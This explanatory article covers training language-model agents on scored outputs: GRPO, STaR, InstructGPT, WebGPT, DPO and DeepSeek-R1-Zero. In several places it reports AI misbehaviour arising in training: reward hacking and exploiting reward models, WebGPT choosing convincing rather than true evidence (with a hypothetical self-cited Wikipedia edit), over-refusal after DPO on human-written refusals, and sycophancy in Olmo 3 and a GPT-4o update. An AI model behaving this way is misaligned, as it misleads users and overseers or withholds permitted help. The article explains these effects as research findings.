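# Training AI agents on judgements of their own answers, plans and reasoning

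## What it means to train an agent on judgements of its own output

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine how likely each possible next token is. An *agent* is such a model working on a task, in one step or many. It may have *tools*, which are things outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model further for the work they want it to do. In one common method, the agent attempts a task, a judge scores its output, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

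The output may be an answer, a plan, a report or a chain of reasoning, and the judge may be a person, another model or a few lines of code that compare two strings. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including all its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output. The method's main appeal is that nobody has to show the agent how to do the task, because checking a result is often far easier than writing out a good way to reach it. However, a single score for a whole rollout doesn't show which part of it was good.

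### From question to final output

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, survey the ways of improving agents after their initial training and sort them by two things: what changes (the agent or its tools) and where the training signal comes from. They describe one round of tool use as a chain:

$$x \rightarrow a \rightarrow y \rightarrow o$$

The agent reads an input $x$ and writes a tool call $a$. The tool returns a result $y$. The agent then reads $x$, $a$ and $y$ and writes its final output $o$. For example, if $x$ is a question about which of two rivers is longer, $a$ is a search query, $y$ is a few passages and $o$ is the name of a river. In a longer task, the agent makes several tool calls and reads each result before writing $o$.

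Training on an *agent-output signal* means looking for the version of the agent, $\mathcal{A}^*$, that scores best on this last link:

$$\mathcal{A}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{O}_{\text{agent}}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $\mathcal{O}_{\text{agent}}$ is a scoring function that depends only on $o$. Two rollouts that end in the same answer get the same reward, even if one used nine searches and the other used none. When the agent has no tools, $a$ and $y$ drop out and the chain becomes $x \rightarrow o$, but the objective does not change. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats reasoning without tools as the special case in which the agent is not allowed to run code.

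The phrase "final output" is slightly loose, because the survey includes plans and reasoning traces among the outputs a judge may evaluate. A grader who reads a proof line by line is therefore still providing an agent-output signal.

### Scoring the search or scoring the answer

The alternative is a *tool-execution signal*, a score computed from $y$, the tool's output. The survey compares the two signals using two pairs of systems, where both systems in a pair are built around the same kind of tool.

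The first pair of examples involves search. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which has the same two lead authors as the survey, trained a small model to rewrite users' queries. In the literature-search task, the model was rewarded for recall, the share of the relevant documents that its search returned, and for keeping to the required format. Its recall on the medical database PubMed was 65.07%, compared with 24.68% for the best earlier system. The model did not have to answer a question afterwards, and its reward did not depend on what a reader might do with the documents. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to search by rewarding only its answer, which had to match a reference string exactly, so good queries were rewarded only when they led to correct answers.

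In the second pair, the tool runs code. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model on programming problems according to how its programs performed on test cases. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name to reason with a Python interpreter. The model reads its code's output, continues reasoning, and gets +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The team deliberately gave no reward for code that merely runs, partly to limit *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by means the designers did not want. A bonus for code that runs would reward trivial programs as much as useful ones.

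These choices trade precision against scope. A test result gives the agent feedback on one specific program, but it does not show whether writing that program was sensible. A score on the final answer depends on everything the agent did, so it can reward good judgement about when to search or compute. However, a wrong answer gets the same score whether it came from a bad query, a misread passage or an arithmetic slip two steps later. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it is harder with an agent-output signal.

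The line between tool-execution signals and agent-output signals is blurred. Jiang and colleagues' survey gives the example of *Rec-R1* (2025), which trains a language model on direct feedback from a product recommendation system. The reward is a tool-execution signal if it comes from the ranking that the system returns, and an agent-output signal if it measures the quality of the agent's recommendation as a whole. The same numbers could serve as both. DeepSeek's model is also hard to classify, because the program it submits to the tests is its final answer. The survey lists the model under tool execution for code and under agent output for mathematics. The distinction is more useful for asking at which step a reward is measured than for sorting rewards into separate categories.

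### Imitating the attempts that passed

Once a judge has scored some outputs, the simplest use of the scores is to throw away the bad outputs and train the model to imitate the rest. Training a model to imitate given examples is called *supervised fine-tuning*.

*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is an early version that uses a model's own reasoning. The researchers showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples, then gave it thousands of questions for which they had the right answers but no worked reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept only the attempts with right answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the improved model try the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

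In a loop like this, the model learns nothing from questions it cannot yet solve. The team therefore showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and added that reasoning to the training data with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone and 73.0% for GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger. On school mathematics problems, the full method scored 10.7% and the answer-only version 5.8%. Both scores are low, but the full method trained on less than a third as many problems.

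The filter checks only the answers, not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right about one time in five, and the reasoning that came before a correct guess goes into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found circular arguments among the attempts with correct answers, where the model stated that the answer must have a certain property and then chose an option because it had that property. Sampling more varied attempts to collect more correct answers made the trained models worse, because it also collected more bad reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

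Imitation has a further trap where tools are concerned. Suppose a dataset pairs questions with correct final answers and contains nothing else. Fine-tuning makes each answer more probable, and the model can get there by memorising facts or by picking up what answers of that sort tend to look like. No term in the calculation depends on whether it searched. Jiang and colleagues therefore write the imitation objective for agents with tools as a sum of two terms, where asterisks mark the examples to imitate:

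$$\log p(a^* \mid x) \;+\; \log p(o^* \mid x, a^*, y)$$

The first term trains the agent to make the call, and the second trains it to answer given the call and its result. The example calls can come from a stronger model, from people, or from the agent's own successful rollouts if the filter keeps those rollouts complete.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets the agent act, scores the result and adjusts the parameters directly in proportion to the score, so that poor attempts count as well as good ones. Most of the systems in later sections rest on one formula, the *policy gradient*. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $w_t$ for the $t$-th token of a rollout, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. Then

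$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient on the left is the direction to move the parameters to raise average reward fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$ is the direction that makes the token $w_t$ more likely after the task and the tokens before it. The *advantage* $A_t$ is how much better the rollout or step did than expected. Training makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and rollouts.

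The judge contributes only a number to this formula. Training doesn't require knowing how the score changes with each word, so the judge can be an exact-match rule or a person's thumbs-up, and the search engine in the middle of the chain can stay a black box. Tokens returned by a tool are usually left out of the sum because the model did not write them. The tokens of the tool call stay in and share the final answer's reward, so rewarding answers can teach an agent to search, provided it already searches sometimes.

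STaR is a crude case of the same thing. If the advantage is 1 for every token of a correct attempt and 0 for every token of a wrong one, the wrong attempts add nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as STaR's leaving them out of the training data. Zelikman and colleagues point out this connection. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) extends it by writing imitation, filtered imitation and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which only the source of the text and the number multiplying each token differ. In its experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, filtered imitation worked much better when the attempts came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model. The two performed about equally early in training, and the gap opened later, as the current model moved away from the starting model.

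### Eight answers to one question

What counts as "better than expected" needs a baseline. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the older standard method, usually trains a second model to predict the reward. That model is typically about as large as the agent, and it has to make predictions for every token although the judge normally scores only the end. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does away with the second model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

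$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. Both methods also cap how much credit an update can earn for shifting a token's probability, and both commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

Take eight answers, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two strong pushes up and the six weak pushes down sum to zero. Paying +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, since the division removes the scale. Other splits work out like this:

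| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, the eight answers are either all wrong or all right, so every reward equals the mean and the top of the fraction is zero for every answer. The bottom is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant there to avoid dividing by zero. These answers produce no update because none of them scored better or worse than the others.

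Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update. The update equals the standard deviation times the difference between two average directions, one that favours the correct answers and one that favours the wrong ones. An evenly split group therefore changes the model most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation gives lopsided groups larger advantages. A single correct answer in eight does get a large advantage, but the group as a whole still changes the model less than an even split would. In GRPO, the update's strength is 0.33 for that group and 0.50 for an even split. Without the division, the strength would be the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.11 for that group and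 0.25 for an even split.

The division thus shifts weight towards very hard and very easy questions. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops it for that reason. It is less clear whether the shift does harm. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. When scores are graded, the division also magnifies small differences, even if they are noise. Eight reports that a judge scores between 0.71 and 0.73 produce advantages as large as those from eight answers of which some are right and some wrong.

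Many groups provide no training signal because their answers are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight answers, that is about 10% at $p$ = 0.25 and 66% at $p$ = 0.05. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that it happens to 44% of groups of eight overall. Another variant, DAPO, discards these groups and samples more questions to replace them.

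*Pass@k*, a standard measure of agents, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task is correct, averaged over the tasks in a test; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For one question and independent attempts it is $1 - (1-p)^k$, so a question with $p$ = 0.25 has a pass@8 of about 0.90, which is also the chance that a group of eight contains a success to learn from. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on hard competition mathematics without tools and found an accuracy of 54.3% and a pass@4 of 66%. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, its pass@4 would have been about 96%. The gap means that the model solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and groups of attempts at either kind of problem tend to be unanimous.

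### Who or what does the judging

A rule is the kind of judge that takes the least compute. A program compares the final answer with a reference, as in Search-R1 and ReTool, or runs submitted code against tests. Rules are fast, and an agent can't easily raise its score with persuasive wording. But they need a task with a checkable answer, and a strict string match rejects a correct answer if its wording differs from the reference.

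Developers can prompt a language model, called a *model judge*, to grade open-ended answers. *Tool-R1* (2025) uses a small model judge to compare its agent's answers with reference answers, on criteria that include factual accuracy and a suitable level of detail. An agent can also act as its own judge by criticising its draft and revising it. This needs no outside help, but an agent that misunderstood the question may repeat the misunderstanding when it judges its answer.

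People can judge almost anything, but far too slowly to score the thousands of rollouts in a training run. The usual solution is to have people compare pairs of outputs, then train a *reward model* on their choices to score new outputs. A model can also make the comparisons. For the general-purpose part of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model for helpfulness built from 66,000 pairs judged by another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, so that an answer's position would not affect the result. DeepSeek did not use reward models for mathematics or code, because it had seen agents learn to exploit them in long training runs. For general questions, it used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more training against them risked reward hacking.

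## InstructGPT and WebGPT, trained on human comparisons of answers

In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI trained two systems, InstructGPT and WebGPT, on people's choices between answers. Both started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT answered without tools, while WebGPT could search and read web pages first. Both products are long outdated, but much of today's preference training still follows their design.

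GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often treated a request as the start of a document. When OpenAI's researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story prompts. People can usually say which of two such stories is better, even though no simple rule can score them.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

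Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from models that had been through the first stage. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict which answer in a pair the contractor had preferred.

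The third stage needed no human labels. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the parameters to raise the scores. Each rollout was a single answer to a single prompt.

### Turning choices into scores

Contractors supplied choices, but PPO needs a number. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores:

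$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the first answer should win 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73% of the time. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

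To fit the reward model, the team minimised

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the reward model already puts the preferred answer 1 point ahead, this loss is 0.31. If it puts that answer 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. The team had to take some care with the pairs. When they shuffled all of them together, each answer turned up in several separate updates and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update solved this, and it also meant that the reward model had to read each answer only once.

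A reward model trained on human comparisons can't be much more consistent than the people who made them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors held out of training. So a reward model predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor's choice would have. Most comparisons were labelled by only one person to save money, so the training data did not show whether a second person would have disagreed about them.

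### The penalty for drifting

The reward model had seen mostly answers from first-stage models. Its scores for very different text are closer to guesses, and PPO will exploit any guess that happens to be too high. The third stage therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

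In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the first-stage model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over prompts and the current model's answers to them. With $\beta$ = 0.1, an answer that training has made 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3 points, so it has to outscore the alternatives by more than that to justify the change. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

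Even with the penalty, the model did worse than GPT-3 after PPO on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Raising $\beta$ greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text worked better. The final InstructGPT models used this method but still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

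### How people rated InstructGPT

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the largest model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed.

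InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text. It did so in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less when the prompt didn't. It showed no improvement on tests for social bias.

InstructGPT also learned habits from the people who compared its answers. When it was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, which may have led them to score hedged answers well even when the outcome was obvious. They acknowledge that the "human preferences" used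 in training were those of a few dozen people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who were following OpenAI's instructions.

### WebGPT's text browser

Contractors comparing two confident paragraphs about an unfamiliar subject are unlikely to spot an invented fact. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to make judging easier by having the agent collect evidence. Most of their questions came from *Explain Like I'm Five*, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations.

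WebGPT browses the web by reading and writing text. At each step it reads a summary containing the question, its past actions and the visible part of the current page, then writes one command. It can send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. It has no other memory of earlier steps. The quote command saves the passage with the page's title and web domain. When browsing ends, the agent gets the question and its saved quotations and writes an answer that cites them. The team blocked pages from Reddit and Quora to stop the agent from copying an existing answer.

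GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so training again began with imitation. People used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, taking around 15 minutes on each. They then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, taking around 10 minutes on each pair, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. The reward model used the same Bradley–Terry formula as InstructGPT's, with a tie counted as half a win for each answer.

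WebGPT received one score for a whole rollout of up to 100 browsing actions, based on its final answer and the quotations supporting it. Raters also marked individual claims as supported or unsupported, but the training used only their overall choice between answers. Training the reward model to predict some of the other markings as well did not make it noticeably more accurate.

For the reinforcement learning, the team again used PPO with a drift penalty. After each rollout, they had the agent write 15 more answers from the same quotations, because the writing step accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than all the browsing did. This extra practice roughly halved the number of rollouts they needed.

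### Choosing the best of 64

WebGPT also used the reward model without training the agent further, through *best-of-n selection*. The agent makes $n$ complete attempts at a question, and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. This worked better than PPO. Raters preferred the best of 64 attempts by the imitation-trained model to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO-trained model to the imitation-trained model only 58% of the time. Combining PPO with selection worked only slightly better than selection alone.

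Part of the advantage comes from the web being unpredictable. An agent with 64 attempts visits many more pages, and the reward model compares the results in hindsight. Nakano and colleagues also note that their comparison data came mainly from imitation-trained models and best-of-n selection, so the reward model was probably more reliable on such answers than on answers from PPO-trained models.

Selection also can't move very far from the starting model. A rollout can be chosen only if it is among the 64 attempts, so selection makes it at most 64 times as likely as before. In the logarithmic units of the drift penalty, that is a drift of at most 4.2. The team stopped PPO on the largest model at a drift of about 12, which left much more room for finding answers that the reward model scored too highly. WebGPT's $\beta$ was 0.02, so a drift of 12 lowered the reward by only 0.24 points, and much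 of the limit on drift came from stopping early.

Selection has the disadvantage of needing 64 rollouts for every question, whereas PPO builds the improvement into the model's parameters. Nakano and colleagues accordingly found PPO somewhat useful when little computing power was available per question. They also report that carefully tuning the imitation-trained model closed much of its initial gap with the PPO version, so comparisons with a hastily trained baseline can overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning.

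### What WebGPT's raters could check

Raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators, who had used the same browser, 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50%, so the comparisons probably helped. In a separate test, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, the team removed WebGPT's citations, hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. The styles still differed, and the raters were not allowed to follow links in the Reddit answers, which may have counted against those answers.

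In the comparisons used for training, raters checked whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a quoted passage, and how trustworthy the source looked. They did not have to do their own research, which the team thought would be too difficult and subjective. (The short instructions for the Reddit test did ask raters to look up claims that weren't obvious.) Leaving out this research made the training judgements more consistent, but it meant that the reward depended on whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true. Raters could see that a quotation backed a claim, but not whether the agent had passed over better pages that reached the opposite conclusion.

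Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure rewards an agent for picking whatever evidence a rater will find convincing. When asked whether dreaming of doing something makes a wish come true, WebGPT drew on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make it so. In a small trial with 60 questions, WebGPT seemed to be inaccurate more often when a question had a conspiracy theory or popular misconception as its premise. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did better than GPT-3 but worse than people, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative.

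WebGPT could only send searches and follow links. If it had also been able to fill in forms, it could have got a high score in another way, by editing Wikipedia and then citing its own edit. Reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened that behaviour if the agent had ever tried it by chance.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is awkward to run. It needs a reward model, a frozen reference model and usually a model that predicts rewards, and the agent has to keep writing new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a way to train on comparisons that keeps the reference model but drops the other requirements. DPO starts from the same objective as InstructGPT's third stage, which is reward minus a drift penalty.

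That objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 point more, the higher-scoring answer becomes $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. That is about 2.7 times for $\beta$ = 1 and 22,000 times for $\beta$ = 0.1.

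This solution can't be used directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is 2 if the model in training gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model does. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ then turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the agent itself:

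$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and updates are largest where the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. If $\beta$ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of $y_w$ and halved that of $y_l$, the bracket is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.14. This corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring $y_w$, so the updates are still large. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at writing single replies in a conversation.

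### What a fixed set of pairs leaves out

DPO and PPO share an objective but train on different answers. PPO scores answers that the current agent writes, while DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs that some model wrote earlier. If the agent develops a bad habit that appears in none of the pairs, no term in DPO's loss directly penalises it. The agent also can't be rewarded for finding a better answer than those in the set. PPO does better on both problems only to the extent that its reward model can be trusted on the new answers.

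It also matters who wrote the pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. The model assigned very low probability to refusals written by people, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Refusals it had written itself caused neither problem. *DeepSeekMath* similarly found that filtered imitation worked better on fresh attempts than on stale ones, although this is a different method from DPO.

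This limitation is more serious for an agent with tools, because a stored rollout contains only the pages that an earlier agent's queries returned. If training changes the queries, the agent will read different pages, and the stored data will include no judgements of how it uses them. Developers can sample new pairs from the improved agent, have them judged and repeat the process, but each round brings back some of the work that DPO was meant to avoid.

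### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is now usually one of several stages. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows this order. Its final stage uses rewards that a program can check.

In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trains the model on checkable tasks and software engineering, then uses reinforcement learning on preferences to improve how it follows instructions and deals with users. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines checkable rewards and preferences in one stage. For the larger model, Super, NVIDIA also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly on preferences, and then trains the main model to match the word probabilities of this and other specialist teachers. NVIDIA uses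 the alignment teacher for 20% of the prompts in the first round of that training and 30% in the second.

The bigger change since InstructGPT is that models, rather than people, can make the comparisons. An early step was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a model also uses those principles to choose between pairs of answers. This reduces the need for human labelling, but, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out, the result depends on how good the principles are.

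Models now supply most of the labels in the best-known open collections. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, examined four of them. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 in the collection for Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe. People compared the 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 and the 22,000 in HelpSteer3. In total, models judged about eleven times as many pairs as people did.

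Olmo 3's developers used no judge for many of their pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that using stronger models to write both answers did not help, but deliberately making the rejected answer worse did. This method may not work in every setting, since *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that similar pairs of strong and weak answers gave disappointing results in tests on small models.

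Preference pairs made without human raters can also teach a model behaviour that nobody intended. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage of training. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone gave a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Human approval doesn't prevent the problem either. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it flattered people.

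*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a reward model like InstructGPT's, which outputs a single number and learns from human comparisons of paired answers through the Bradley–Terry formula. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaced it with a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, citing evidence that such models generalise better and are harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), this judge reads two answers, works through their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for a group of 16. For the Nemotron 3.5 alignment teacher, each answer is instead compared with one fixed reply from Google's open model Gemma 4, so 16 answers need only 16 comparisons.

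Models now judge individual rollouts during training, but these recipes still use human judgements. NVIDIA trained its generative judges largely on human choices, from HelpSteer3 and from votes on a public website where users compare chatbots, and it collected new preference data for Nemotron 3.5.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training method that uses still less human input. DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single number and had the agent itself grade answers to hard-to-check tasks against written criteria. It trained the agent to judge and to answer at the same time. The company reports robust scores from a minimal set of human annotations. However, the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent because they share parameters.

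## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on correct final answers without tools

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem that has a definite answer, so no person or model needs to judge it. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported the results of training a model this way. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models. R1-Zero started reinforcement learning without first imitating any demonstrations, and R1 is a more polished successor for general use. A revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September with a long supplement on data, costs and failures.

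The Chinese company Moonshot AI reached a similar result with Kimi k1.5 around the same time. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the advances of Kimi k1.5, R1 and OpenAI's o1 mainly to large-scale reinforcement learning on answers a program can check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The paper also started a long dispute over what such training adds to a model.

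### A base model, a template and two rules

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It had been trained only to continue text, using 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers because it hypothesized that human solutions would narrow what the model tried, since people often leave their checking and second thoughts out of what they write.

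Each question went into a short fixed template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers, with each part in its own pair of tags. It contains no advice on how to reason.

The mathematics set had 26,000 questions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. Every answer was a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. One rule gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek gave no scores for individual steps, which it found hard to define and to judge. (The run also included programming, science and logic questions, with their own checks.)

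Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update. If the model makes a mistake partway through an attempt, notices it, goes back and ends with the right answer, training makes the words that led it to go back more likely, along with everything else in the attempt. The reward has no term for checking work, so training could reinforce checking only through attempts that end in a correct answer.

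DeepSeek penalised the model only lightly for drifting from a reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 updates. Attempts could run to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and twice that afterwards. The run took 10,400 updates, or about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding the much larger cost of the base model.

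### Longer answers and more re-checking

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, an older collection of problems with five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels. Most of the later improvement came on the hardest level, where accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

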